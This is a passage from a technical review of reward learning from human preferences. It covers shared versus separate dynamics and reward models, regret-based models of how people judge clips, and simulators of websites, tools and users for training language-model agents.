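With 50 labels on two-legged walking, PEBBLE scored 0.06 both with and without this training, while the two REED variants scored 0.18 and 0.28. With 1,000 labels, the altered images raised PEBBLE's score from 0.11 to 0.46, but REED still did better, at 0.61 and 0.68. So extra image training explains part of REED's improvement when labels are plentiful, but almost none when they are scarce. On the running task with 250 labels, however, PEBBLE with altered images matched REED's contrastive variant and beat its distillation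 variant, although no method scored above 0.14.

This control is also inconclusive, because the altered images train only the state encoder, whereas REED trains the representation of states and actions together. A closer comparison would keep REED's network and shuffle the next states, so that the encoders received the same inputs but could not learn the real dynamics from them.

### When predicting the future teaches nothing

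The distillation variant failed completely on the robot-arm tasks when the agent received numerical measurements instead of images. Its encoder gave every state the same representation, a failure called representation collapse. The model can then predict the next representation with perfect similarity, but z contains nothing the reward layer can use. Collapse was more likely here because a robot arm's surroundings change little from moment to moment.

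The contrastive variant avoids this because identical representations would leave it guessing among the candidates. If c is the cosine similarity between the prediction and a candidate, training gives that candidate a weight of

$$e^{c/\tau}$$

where τ was 0.005. A candidate with a similarity of 0.99 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with 0.98, so even small differences between states matter.

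Too much training on the dynamics can also harm the reward model without causing a collapse. On the image version of the sweeping task, Metcalf and colleagues found that updating the encoders at every session made the reward model worse at predicting preferences, so they updated them only every fifth session.

### What people care about may not help prediction

The encoder can also fail more subtly, by dropping only some of the information in a state. Suppose one bed in the garden contains roses in some weeks and weeds in others. The robot's wheels behave the same way on both, so an encoder that ignores the plants can still predict its own next representation perfectly, but the owner cares a great deal about the difference. If z is the same for roses and weeds, fitting only the reward layer cannot teach the robot to tell them apart, however many labels the owner provides.

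REED is less exposed to this because its labels also adjust the encoders. The labels then have to train part of the representation as well as the reward, which reduces the saving in human feedback.

Recent theory describes the same problem in joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which also predict representations of future observations. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) distinguishes keeping enough information to predict transitions from keeping enough to recover the full underlying state, which requires more from training. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) notes that these models favour information that is easy to predict, even if it has little to do with control. It also warns that common safeguards against collapse check only that representations vary, so an encoder can satisfy them without capturing any information about the dynamics.

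One remedy is to also train the encoder on something else that matters. In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) study an encoder that learns to predict both its next representation and an extra quantity. They prove that in a deterministic environment, if both errors reach zero, any two observations that differ in their dynamics or in the extra quantity must get different representations. If the extra quantity were the owner's reward, the encoder would have to separate roses from weeds. In practice, the labels would have to include enough examples of both plants, since the theorem assumes zero error everywhere.

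There is some evidence that this helps. In *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025) found that a representation that accounts for both rewards and dynamics performed better in several settings than one based only on dynamics. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes reward prediction as a way to make an agent encode what its task requires, especially when rewards are frequent.

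But such features may not suit the next user, just as a dynamics model trained partly on one user's reward may not. *LeWorldModel* (2026) trains its world model without rewards for a related reason, to keep it useful for many tasks.

### How dynamics errors can reach the reward

The dynamics model in the earlier example wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the hedge beside the charger. A separate reward model can still learn from labels on real clips that this move achieves nothing. If the two models share weights, however, z for driving into the hedge may be close to z for reaching the charger, so the reward layer will tend to score both moves highly.

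The two errors then reinforce each other, because a planner would predict both that it will reach the charger and that the move taking it there will earn a high reward. Penalties for disagreement between models might not help if all the models share the faulty encoder. REED avoids the planning half of this problem because its agent acts in the real environment, but a system that plans with its dynamics model would still face it. The REED experiments did not measure how often such errors spread.

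### Adding a reward to a pretrained model

REED trains its encoders from scratch for each task. Another approach is to train only a small reward model on the internal representations of a large pretrained model.

In DROPJ, the car-racing system, the reward model uses what the world model has learned. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a recurrent network keeps a memory of earlier moments. The reward model receives both, along with the action.

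DROPJ's encoder is less likely than REED's to discard the roses, because it has to learn to reconstruct the whole image. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) makes a similar distinction between methods that predict representations and methods that predict observations. But reconstruction doesn't make the reward model robust. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the car still drove well when they changed the colour of either the grass or the road, but drove much worse when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with safety and green with danger.

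*Through the PRISM* (Wu, Po and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model on a video generator. PRISM keeps the generator's weights fixed, takes the representations from its first 12 layers, and trains about 22 million new parameters to predict which of two videos people prefer. The generator predicts what videos look like but not how they respond to an agent's actions, so it is only partly comparable to a dynamics model.

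The researchers also tried using the labels to retrain the whole generator, which had 1.3 billion parameters. The next table compares the two approaches. The first two rows give the percentage of human preferences predicted correctly, and the last gives a benchmark score for the generator's videos after training it on each reward. Without that training, the generator scored 78.9.

| Test | Generator unchanged | Generator retrained |
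|---|---|---|
| Videos like those in training | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Videos from another benchmark | 72.9 | 63.2 |
| Quality after training on the reward | 80.9 | 68.3 |

The retrained reward model was slightly better on familiar videos and much worse on unfamiliar ones. A generator trained to score well on it produced blurry, washed-out videos. This suggests that when labels are scarce relative to the size of the network, training on them should not change the shared features. The comparison doesn't show that sharing beats a separate reward model, because both versions started from the same generator.

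The pretrained features also mattered. A reward model built on a newer generator with 1.3 billion parameters did better than one built on an older generator with 2 billion. Using only the first five layers instead of 12 reduced accuracy on the other benchmark from 72.9% to 66.9%.

| System | What trained the shared features | Do labels change them? | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| REED | The agent's own transitions | Yes | 50 to 2,000 for walking and running, 2,500 to 20,000 for robot arms, all simulated |
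| DROPJ | 600 recorded episodes | No | 500 from a person |
| PRISM | Video generation | No | 26,391 pairs judged by people |

PRISM's count understates the human effort. Three annotators judged each pair on three qualities, so the training set took about 237,500 judgements, not counting those on pairs that Wu and colleagues discarded because the judgements conflicted. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) also uses a video generator as a reward model.

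*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) uses no human preference labels. It trains one linear layer on top of an unchanged model of images and text, using automatically made pairs, such as a web caption and an altered version of it. This did better than GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on one benchmark. The choice of pairs determined what the layer learned. Pairs designed to catch invented details in captions reduced those errors but lowered accuracy on the general benchmark. Automatic pairs can therefore replace human labels only where someone knows how to generate pairs that reflect what people want.

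None of these studies trained reward models with and without pretrained features on the same human labels, so it is unknown how many labels these features save outside REED's simulated tasks.

Sharing features also ties the reward model to a particular encoder. PRISM can score videos from any generator that uses the same encoder, but it has to convert other videos to images and encode them again. Similarly, if a robot retrains its world model after the garden changes, the old reward layer may not fit the new representations. If the robot has kept the labelled clips as images, it can encode them again and refit the reward without asking the owner for more feedback.

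## Do people's preferences tell us only about the reward?

The case for learning the reward separately assumes that a person's label depends only on the reward within the two clips being compared. If people also consider what would happen after a clip ends, their labels also depend on the dynamics, or on what they believe the dynamics to be. Experiments suggest that people do judge this way. An agent can still learn a good policy from such labels, but the reward it learns may fail when the environment changes.

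### Summed reward and regret

Imagine a robot at the start of three paths. Once it has chosen one, it can't turn back. The left path has one coin on its first square and then a dead end. The right path leads after a few steps to a chest of 10 coins, and the middle path is empty. The owner cares only about coins, each worth a reward of 1. In clip A the robot steps left and picks up the coin. In clip B it steps right and picks up nothing.

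Clip A has a total reward of 1 and clip B has 0, so the usual Bradley-Terry formula predicts that the owner prefers A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. But an owner who knows about the chest would surely pick B.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. Let V*(s) be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state s onwards, and let R be the reward inside the clip. If nothing is random,

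$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\big(R+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

At the fork, V* is 10. Clip A collects a reward of 1 and ends where no more is available, so its regret is 9. Clip B collects no reward but ends where 10 is still available, so its regret is 0. Using the same formula with negative regret in place of total reward, the predicted probability that the owner prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁹), or about 0.0001.

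When outcomes are random, the regret of a step is V*(s) − Q*(s,a), where Q* is the expected total reward from taking action a and acting perfectly afterwards. Its negative is the optimal advantage A*(s,a), which is zero for the best action and below zero for any worse one. This version of regret ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a poor decision even if the ticket wins.

V* and Q* both depend on the dynamics, so someone who judges by regret answers according to what they believe the dynamics are.

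### How people judged a delivery van

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts with a game in which a van drives around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. Each move costs 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, and some squares have coins or roadblocks. The researchers taught the rewards to participants as sums of money, so they could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every clip. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

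Each account's score is its average cross-entropy loss on answers not used for fitting. Guessing has a loss of 0.69, summed reward 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to giving the actual answers a typical probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret predicted better, but neither account predicted well, partly because participants could call a tie, and each tie has a loss of at least 0.69 under either account.

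A more direct test used pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, which they would not do if they considered only the reward within the clips.

The choice of account also affected how many labels the system needed. With sets of about 18 to 90 labels, fitting regret produced a near-optimal policy more often than fitting summed reward. With about 180 labels or more, both methods always produced one. This comparison probably overstates how well summed reward works, because the researchers had collected extra clips specifically to help it, and without them it did worse than driving at random.

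More recent work also supports this view. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained some people to judge by summed reward, then asked them about a different game. The trained group's answers fitted summed reward less well than an untrained group's answers fitted regret.

This evidence all comes from small grid games whose rewards the researchers had taught to the participants. It still casts doubt on many of the label counts from simulated experiments, because the programs that supplied those labels mostly compared summed rewards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) argues that simulated labels should be based on regret, since labels that compare the summed reward of short clips don't match human judgements.

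### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Most systems fit a summed reward, whatever people are judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out what such a system learns from people who judge by regret. Both accounts use the same formula, except that one sums reward over the clip and the other sums optimal advantage. With enough labels, the system therefore learns the optimal advantage and treats it as a reward. At the fork, it would score the step to the right at 0, the step to the left at −9 and the step onto the middle path at −10.

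As long as the dynamics stay the same, this mistake does little harm. If the best action in every state scores 0, no policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 by always taking an action with the highest score, which is also a best action under the true reward. The agent doesn't have to look ahead, because the scores already include the later consequences of each step. In simulations, a standard learning algorithm learned faster from these scores than from the true reward. Knox and colleagues suggest that this explains why fitting summed rewards has worked so well in practice.

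But the learned scores of the best actions may not be exactly 0, because labels on clips of equal length can't determine a constant added to every step, as with any summed reward. If a robot can walk in a circle and each lap has a slightly positive total, it can get a higher total by circling forever than by finishing its task. If every lap has a negative total, it will end the episode even when it should keep going.

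Knox and colleagues reduced this problem by letting some clips continue past the end of the episode, where every step has a true reward of 0. This moved the best scores closer to 0, but not to 0. In 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, they also compared treating the scores as rewards with always taking the highest-scoring action. The results differed in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the better method was the one they had predicted from whether the best loop had a positive or negative total.

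### Moving the treasure

Now the owner moves the chest to the end of the middle path. The owner still wants coins, and only the consequences of each step have changed. The robot learns the new dynamics perfectly and keeps its old reward model, which scores a step by its square, its direction and the number of coins it picks up.

| First step | Coins picked up | Learned score | Coins to come, before the move | Coins to come, after the move |
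|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | −9 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | −10 | 0 | 10 |

The three first steps look the same as before, so their scores don't change. The reward model must also score two events that no clip showed: reaching the chest's old square and finding nothing there, and picking up 10 coins on the middle path. If it scores both near 0, as it did every good step before, the right path totals about 0 and the middle path about −10, so the robot walks to the empty square. With the true reward of 1 per coin and the same dynamics model, the robot would have taken the middle path and collected 10 coins.

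This undermines a main reason for learning reward and dynamics separately, which is that a robot can keep its reward when it relearns its dynamics after a change. If the owner of the rainy garden judged by regret, a summed reward fitted to the old labels also contains the owner's expectations about dry weather.

### Comparing actions instead of clips

Zhan and colleagues give a version of REGIME that assumes from the start that people judge by advantage. The labeller sees one state and two possible actions, and prefers the first with probability

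$$P(a_1\succ a_0)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(A^*(s,a_1)-A^*(s,a_0))}}$$

They take this kind of comparison from *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or $K$-wise Comparisons* (2023), which assumes that people compare the expected total reward following each action.

REGIME's label bound grows with κ². In the action version, κ depends on the most reward that a single wrong action can lose, rather than on the largest total reward of a trajectory. If a trajectory's total reward can reach 6 but no single mistake loses more than 1, κ drops from 405 to 5.1, and κ² becomes about 6,350 times smaller. This would restore REGIME's saving in the case where nearly certain answers had eliminated it.

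The improvement depends on mistakes being easy to recover from. At the fork, a wrong first step loses up to 10, which is as much as any trajectory can earn, so κ doesn't shrink. The action version also assumes that the advantage, rather than the reward, is linear in known features. Such features are harder to find because they must describe an action's consequences as well as what people want.

Part of the reduction in human feedback comes from the labeller's knowledge. Someone who can tell which of two actions will turn out better has already done the planning. The algorithm therefore returns a policy that takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state, without returning a reward function. If the owner moves the chest, the robot needs new labels because it has no reward function to plan with.

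### Which differences between rewards matter?

Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues described a way to change a reward without changing which policies are best, called potential-based shaping. It takes any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of an episode, and sets

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel, except for −Φ at the starting state. Every episode from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds under any dynamics.

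The learned advantage at the fork looks like an example of shaping, with V* as Φ. The robot still planned wrongly with it because shaping cancels only if every transition has the right score. For the robot to plan correctly after the move, arriving at the chest's old square and finding nothing would have to score −10. That transition could not occur while the owner was labelling, so the labels did not constrain its score.

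*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which differences between rewards cannot be detected even with unlimited data. If people judge by summed reward, make mistakes as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, and compare clips of every kind, their answers determine the reward of every transition except those that can't happen. If people compare only complete trajectories from the start, their answers also leave some shaping undetermined, but this is harmless.

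Knox and colleagues describe a gamble that wins 11 or loses 10 with equal probability, while declining it earns 0. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average, but it would be worth −0.5 if the prize were 9. A person who always picks the clip with the higher summed reward ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, so we can't learn from their answers whether the robot should gamble. Mistakes help because how often a person makes them carries information about the size of the gap between the clips' summed rewards.

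Regret-based labels leave more of the reward undetermined, because regret depends on a step's average outcome. Suppose the garden robot's moves succeed nine times in ten, and the owner doesn't mind whether the wheels slip. A false reward might add 1 to the true reward for every successful move and subtract 9 for every slip. The average change is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so regret-based labels can't distinguish the false reward from the true one, and both lead to the same policy.

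Then it rains, and the wheels slip three times in ten. The false reward now adds an average of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 to every attempted move, so the robot would no longer go to a charger worth 3 that was two moves away. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this: if the data depend only on the values of actions, a reward can fit them perfectly under the old dynamics and still have any average value under the new dynamics for the actions whose outcomes have changed. The theorem assumes that the reward can depend on the next state as well as on the state and action.

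Knox and colleagues (2022) prove that regret-based labels identify the reward, but that summed-reward labels sometimes fail to. They count a reward as identified if it gives the right policies in the environment where people gave the labels, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a different environment.

A system can reduce the ambiguity by gathering feedback under more than one set of dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when the system infers the reward from an expert's demonstrations of the task. Earlier work had shown that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. The paper's algorithm first collects demonstrations in each available environment in turn until its reward estimate is reliable, then repeatedly selects the environment where another demonstration would add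 the most information. In experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

These results are also relevant to comparisons, because an expert who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage makes the same choices, on average, as a labeller in the action version of REGIME. A robotics laboratory can often change the friction or the weight of an object easily, so it could also ask for labels under several conditions. The method assumes that the reward is linear in known features and that the expert is close to optimal in each environment.

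### Changing the question or the clip

If people don't naturally judge by summed reward, perhaps a system can ask them to. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried several ways to move people's answers towards one account or the other. The first experiment had about 40 people per group, and the others had nine or ten.

| Change | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Display the calculated figure beside each clip | Clear | Clear |
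| Train people in the same game | Clear | Clear |
| Train people in another game | Clear | None |
| Reword the question | Small | Too small to be sure |

The first method is impractical because it requires already knowing the reward, but rewording the question takes almost no effort. The researchers replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making". In a version of the game with random tunnels, however, a question meant to draw attention to outcomes significantly moved people towards regret instead, so designers should test a wording's effect before relying on it.

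Answers that fit an account of preferences more closely did not always produce a better policy. In the same game, people trained to judge by summed reward did so, but the rewards learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to gaps in what can be identified from summed-reward labels. They suggest collecting both kinds of answer. With a lottery, for example, one kind shows that winning is better than losing, and the other shows that buying the ticket was a bad idea.

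A system can also show people clips that run to the end of the episode. If two such clips start in the same state and contain no randomness, summed reward and regret make the same prediction. At the fork, the complete trip collects 1 coin on the left path and 10 on the other, so both accounts predict that the owner picks the left path with probability 0.0001. The owner no longer has to imagine what comes next, so the label reflects the coins collected.

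Complete episodes take longer to watch, and one answer about a long trip shows little about which step mattered. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses complete trajectories for its simulated labels despite these drawbacks. A learned dynamics model could extend short clips to their endings without any real driving. However, Bhamidipaty and colleagues point out that people may then prefer an impossible clip because it reaches the goal faster.

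### Separating wishes from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning what people want and what they expect as two separate functions. They score a clip by

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{\text{end}})$$

where V is what the person expects to follow, whether or not the person is right. Clip A scores 1 + 0 and clip B scores 0 + 10, so the model again predicts that the owner almost always picks B. But it attributes the 10 to V and leaves the reward for stepping right at 0. When the chest moves, the robot can discard V and keep r.

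The labels make it possible to distinguish the two functions because V depends only on where a clip ends. If two clips end in the same state, V cancels, and the label depends only on the rewards along the way.

The two-function model also keeps people's mistaken beliefs from distorting the learned reward. Marklund and Van Roy give the example of a robot near the left edge of a grid, with treasure at the far right. A person who wrongly thinks that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right will prefer a clip that heads left. A system that assumes regret and uses the true dynamics would infer that the person wants something at the left edge. The two-function model instead assigns a high expectation to the left edge, and the reward remains correct. If people actually judge clips by summed reward, the model can set V to zero, so using it loses little.

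The theorem guarantees a correct reward under certain conditions. One condition is that the person expects the effects of any clip to wear off eventually, so the guarantee doesn't cover a permanent dead end unless the robot starts again afterwards. The evidence that the method works in practice comes from simulated choices.

People's preferences may also depend on their beliefs about the robot's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) replace the optimal advantage with the advantage under the policy the labeller expects the robot to follow. If the owner thinks the robot will get lost on the right path 19 times in 20, stepping right is worth only 0.5 coins on average, and the owner prefers the left path with probability 0.62. This belief reverses the owner's most likely answer, even though the owner wants the same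 things and knows the same map.

When Dandekar and colleagues changed what participants believed about an agent's abilities, the participants' preferences changed significantly. The researchers argue that labellers should ideally judge according to what the agent will be able to do after training. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A labeller who assumes perfect driving will choose the cliff road, and a car trained on that answer may drive off the cliff. Labels could therefore go out of date as an agent improves, even if neither the environment nor the owner's wishes change.

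*SP3O* (2026) makes a weaker assumption than the regret account, which requires people to know the best possible behaviour. *SP3O* assumes only that people understand the consequences of the policy they are judging, which they can partly learn by watching the clips.

### Using the dynamics model to interpret labels

An agent that has already learned the dynamics can also fit the regret account directly. To predict an answer, it uses its dynamics model to calculate V* and Q* for each reward it considers. At the fork, suppose the unknown reward is c for each coin and nothing else. Stepping left then has a regret of 10c − c = 9c, and stepping right has a regret of 0. The owner's answers imply a difference of 9 between the two regrets, so c must be 1. With that reward and the new dynamics, the robot takes the middle path.

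Solving the planning problem again for each candidate reward would be slow. Knox and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by choosing a set of policies in advance and calculating the reward features each would collect from every state. The value of a policy under any linear reward is then a weighted sum of those features, and the highest value in the set approximates V*. REGIME already computes similar totals for its policies when it chooses questions. Knox and colleagues' method was still slower than fitting summed rewards, its training was unstable, and a good set of policies may be hard to find in a complex environment.

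Fitting regret also changes the mathematics of the separation. In the log-likelihood, the part for labels now depends on the dynamics parameters φ as well as the reward parameters θ:

$$\sum_{\text{labels}}\log \hat P_{\theta,\phi}(\text{label}\mid \text{clips})$$

The part for transitions also depends on φ, so maximising each part separately no longer gives the same result as maximising the whole. The agent can still learn φ from transitions alone, hold it fixed and use the labels only for θ, but any error in φ would then affect the learned reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses a related case, in which the agent can't see the full state and uses its dynamics model to estimate it. There, some of the error in the learned reward comes from the limited number of labels and some from the inaccurate model, so extra labels alone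 can't remove all of it.

Letting the labels adjust φ as well would cause a different problem, because the labels reflect the labeller's beliefs about the dynamics. If the owner wrongly thinks a gate is open, the robot's dynamics model could learn the same mistake. Earlier work by Gong and Zhang, which Dandekar and colleagues describe, instead infers the person's beliefs about the dynamics alongside the reward, so the robot can keep a separate model for its own planning.

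A robot that fits regret can keep its labels when the environment changes, but it also has to keep the old dynamics model to interpret them. The owner chose the right path when the chest was there. If the robot interpreted that choice using the new map, it would infer that the owner wanted to avoid coins.

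## Does the argument apply to language models and AI agents?

A language model that writes a single answer has no dynamics to learn, so learning them separately can't save any labels. An AI agent that browses websites, runs code or talks with someone over many turns does have dynamics to learn, because it can't calculate how websites, tools and people will respond. Researchers have recently trained simulators of all three on large collections of recordings. Agents trained with these simulators improved, but the experiments did not measure how many human labels a simulator saves.

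### A language model already knows its dynamics

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its state is the text so far, its action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. If the text is "The robot reached the" and the model picks "charger", the next state is "The robot reached the charger" with probability 1, whereas the garden robot's moves can fail.

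In the usual training setup, a reward model scores the finished answer and the episode ends there. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) therefore describes the problem as a one-step contextual bandit, with the whole answer as the action. With only one step, the dynamics error $e_P$ in the earlier bounds is zero, and the term $|S|^2|A|d$, which accounts for REGIME's saving, disappears.

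Every label is already about the quality of an answer. The model can also write as many candidate answers as needed without human help, and none of them is impossible, unlike a clip of a robot driving through a hedge.

### Choosing which answers to label

A developer can still save labels by choosing which answers people compare. Ji, He and Gu (2024) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* with a method called ADPO, which builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a language model on labelled pairs without a separate reward model. It measures an answer's reward by how much more probable training has made the answer.

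ADPO requests a label only if the two answers' rewards differ by less than 1.5, which means the model gives neither answer more than an 82% chance of being preferred. Otherwise it uses the model's own prediction as the label. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its text and label counts fit this rule.) The scores below are averages over six benchmarks.

| Training | Labels | Average score |
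|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, all labels | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without its own predictions | 43,000 | 58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

ADPO beat DPO with about half the labels, but DPO had almost reached its final score by the halfway point. Choosing which pairs to label didn't help on its own, since the version that only skipped pairs the model was already confident about did slightly worse than DPO stopped early. ADPO's lead came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. On the other five, ADPO averaged 0.3 points less than DPO.

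Later results are stronger. The best method in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* generates 16 answers to each prompt and selects the pair whose ranking 100 small reward networks disagree about most. A reward model trained on real human feedback then chooses between the two answers, in place of a person. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the method selected "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." With fewer than 20,000 choices, the method matched ordinary training with 200,000. Some of this gain came from updating the models throughout training, which helped even with randomly chosen pairs. The paper also extrapolates to a thousandfold saving at a million choices.

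*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat standard ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Its best methods favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, nearly the opposite of ADPO's rule. Both rules make sense because a close comparison can teach a reward model more, while a clear one gives the language model a better example of what to do and what to avoid.

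The labels that Ji and colleagues describe as human probably came from an AI judge. They used the dataset that trained Zephyr, which Melikidze and colleagues list among the models trained on AI-judged answers.

### Learning how websites respond

A web agent can't always tell from a page what a click will do. Pressing a button may open a form, place an order or produce an error, and some of these outcomes are hard to undo. The original argument applies because recordings of past visits show what followed each click, and nobody has to judge the recordings.

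In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters to predict the next web page from the instruction and the earlier pages and actions. They represented most pages as accessibility trees, text outlines like those screen readers use. Of the 1.06 million training trajectories, 293,000 came from programs that clicked at random, 38,000 from agents exploring with their own goals, and 94,000 from successful runs by agents carrying out assigned tasks. The rest included existing datasets, general text and copies of the recordings in other formats.

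The researchers then generated 8,000 trajectories inside the simulator, keeping only successful ones, and trained agents on them. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on working websites such as shops and forums, the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter agent rose from 9.8% to 20.7%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter agent rose from 15.1% to 24.3%. These results compare the agents only with themselves before this training, so they don't show whether simulated practice is as good as practice on real websites. Using the simulator to look ahead before each action helped less, raising the score on a set of simpler tasks from 64.3 to at most 67.5.

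Xiao and colleagues report that the simulator tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that fit whatever the agent has just done. This makes model exploitation more likely, and keeping only runs that appear successful can make it worse. Suppose 200 of 1,000 simulated runs would really succeed, and the simulator wrongly shows success in a tenth of the other 800. The filter then keeps 280 runs, and 80 of them (29%) train the agent to do something that fails on the real site.

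The paper gives no count of human preference labels. Rules and language models did the filtering and scoring, so the experiment shows that an agent can learn from unlabelled recordings of the web, but not that this reduces the feedback people must give.

*EnvSimBench* (2026) describes the same danger more generally: an agent trained in a hallucinated environment optimises a corrupted reward. This can happen even if the reward and the dynamics share no weights. A program that correctly checks whether an order went through can still give the wrong reward in a simulator, because the simulated outcome it checks may be wrong.

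### Tools with hidden states

Some consequences don't appear on the screen until much later. If an agent deletes a file called report.txt, the computer may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file ten steps later should fail. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) handles this by giving the simulator an explicit record of the current state, along with a reference book that a language model compiles from old recordings. In tests on two text games, actions that agents chose in this simulator remained valid in the real games more often than actions chosen in a simulator that had only a prompt. The approach is meant for systems that developers can no longer reach, such as a company's internal software.

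Simulated tools may also be too reliable. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) points out that simulated tools return clean results, while real ones time out, fail halfway or reject requests sent too quickly.

If an agent can run code in an isolated container and then reset it, it can use the real dynamics and has less need for a learned model. The Qwen team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) still argues for simulators in such settings, explicitly for reasons other than cost. The team trained a world model on more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. A simulator can create situations that rarely occur in practice, such as a search that returns only part of the answer, and the team reports larger gains with a simulator than from training in real environments alone. The team also trained a single model both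 to predict the environment and to act in it, so the two tasks share parameters.

### When the environment is a person

In a conversation, the next state depends on what the other person says. Suh, Raj and colleagues therefore treat the user as the transition dynamics in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model on the users' side of WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then trained a smaller assistant in conversations of up to five turns with this simulated user. Two other language models scored each conversation.

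The researchers trained a second assistant in the same way, but with an ordinary language model told to play the user. Then 283 people used the assistants for writing tasks, comparing two at a time. They preferred the assistant trained with the WildChat simulator to the original 58.1% of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-played user to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no real improvement.

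The two assistants scored 88.7 and 88.5 out of 100 with the role-played user, but 82.5 and 72.9 with the WildChat simulator. Testing each assistant only with its own training partner would have hidden this difference.

The better assistant did not improve significantly at mathematics or coding, and some people found its answers too long. Suh and colleagues also warn that the simulator must stay realistic as the assistant changes. The simulator's data come from people's reactions to two older assistants, so it may poorly predict reactions to a very different one.

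The study collected at least 1,350 human preferences, but only to compare the finished assistants, not to train them. Like WebWorld, it shows that learned dynamics can help an agent, but not that they reduce the number of human labels needed.

### Cooperative simulated users

The role-played user probably failed because developers train language models to be helpful, and real users often aren't. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and shopping tasks. The simulated users gave too much information at once and seldom objected when the agent made a mistake. On a 0-to-100 scale of resemblance to people, the best simulated user scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

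*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that such cooperation makes an agent look much better than it is. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real users but in 82.4% to 84.4% when three leading language models played the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, concludes that the gap between simulated training and real use is widest for user simulation.

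Training user models on real conversations is not a complete solution. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) finds that models trained this way behave more like real users than role-played users do. But in the customer-service tests of Zhou and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter model from that work scored only 62.0. The model's small size may partly explain the low score, and so may the difference between general chat and a customer with a specific complaint.

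### What users do and what they want

Nobody has to judge conversation logs, but people still have to produce every message in them. A company with a popular chatbot gets these messages as a by-product, while a hospital that wants to simulate its patients may have to pay for messages or may not be allowed to use them.

A user's actions also depend on what the user wants, which logs don't record. Suppose 60% of logged conversations end with the user saying thanks. If satisfied users say thanks 80% of the time and dissatisfied users 40%, then half the users were satisfied. If dissatisfied users instead say thanks 50% of the time, only a third were satisfied. Both explanations fit the logs equally well, so a simulator could imitate users perfectly without showing how many got what they wanted.

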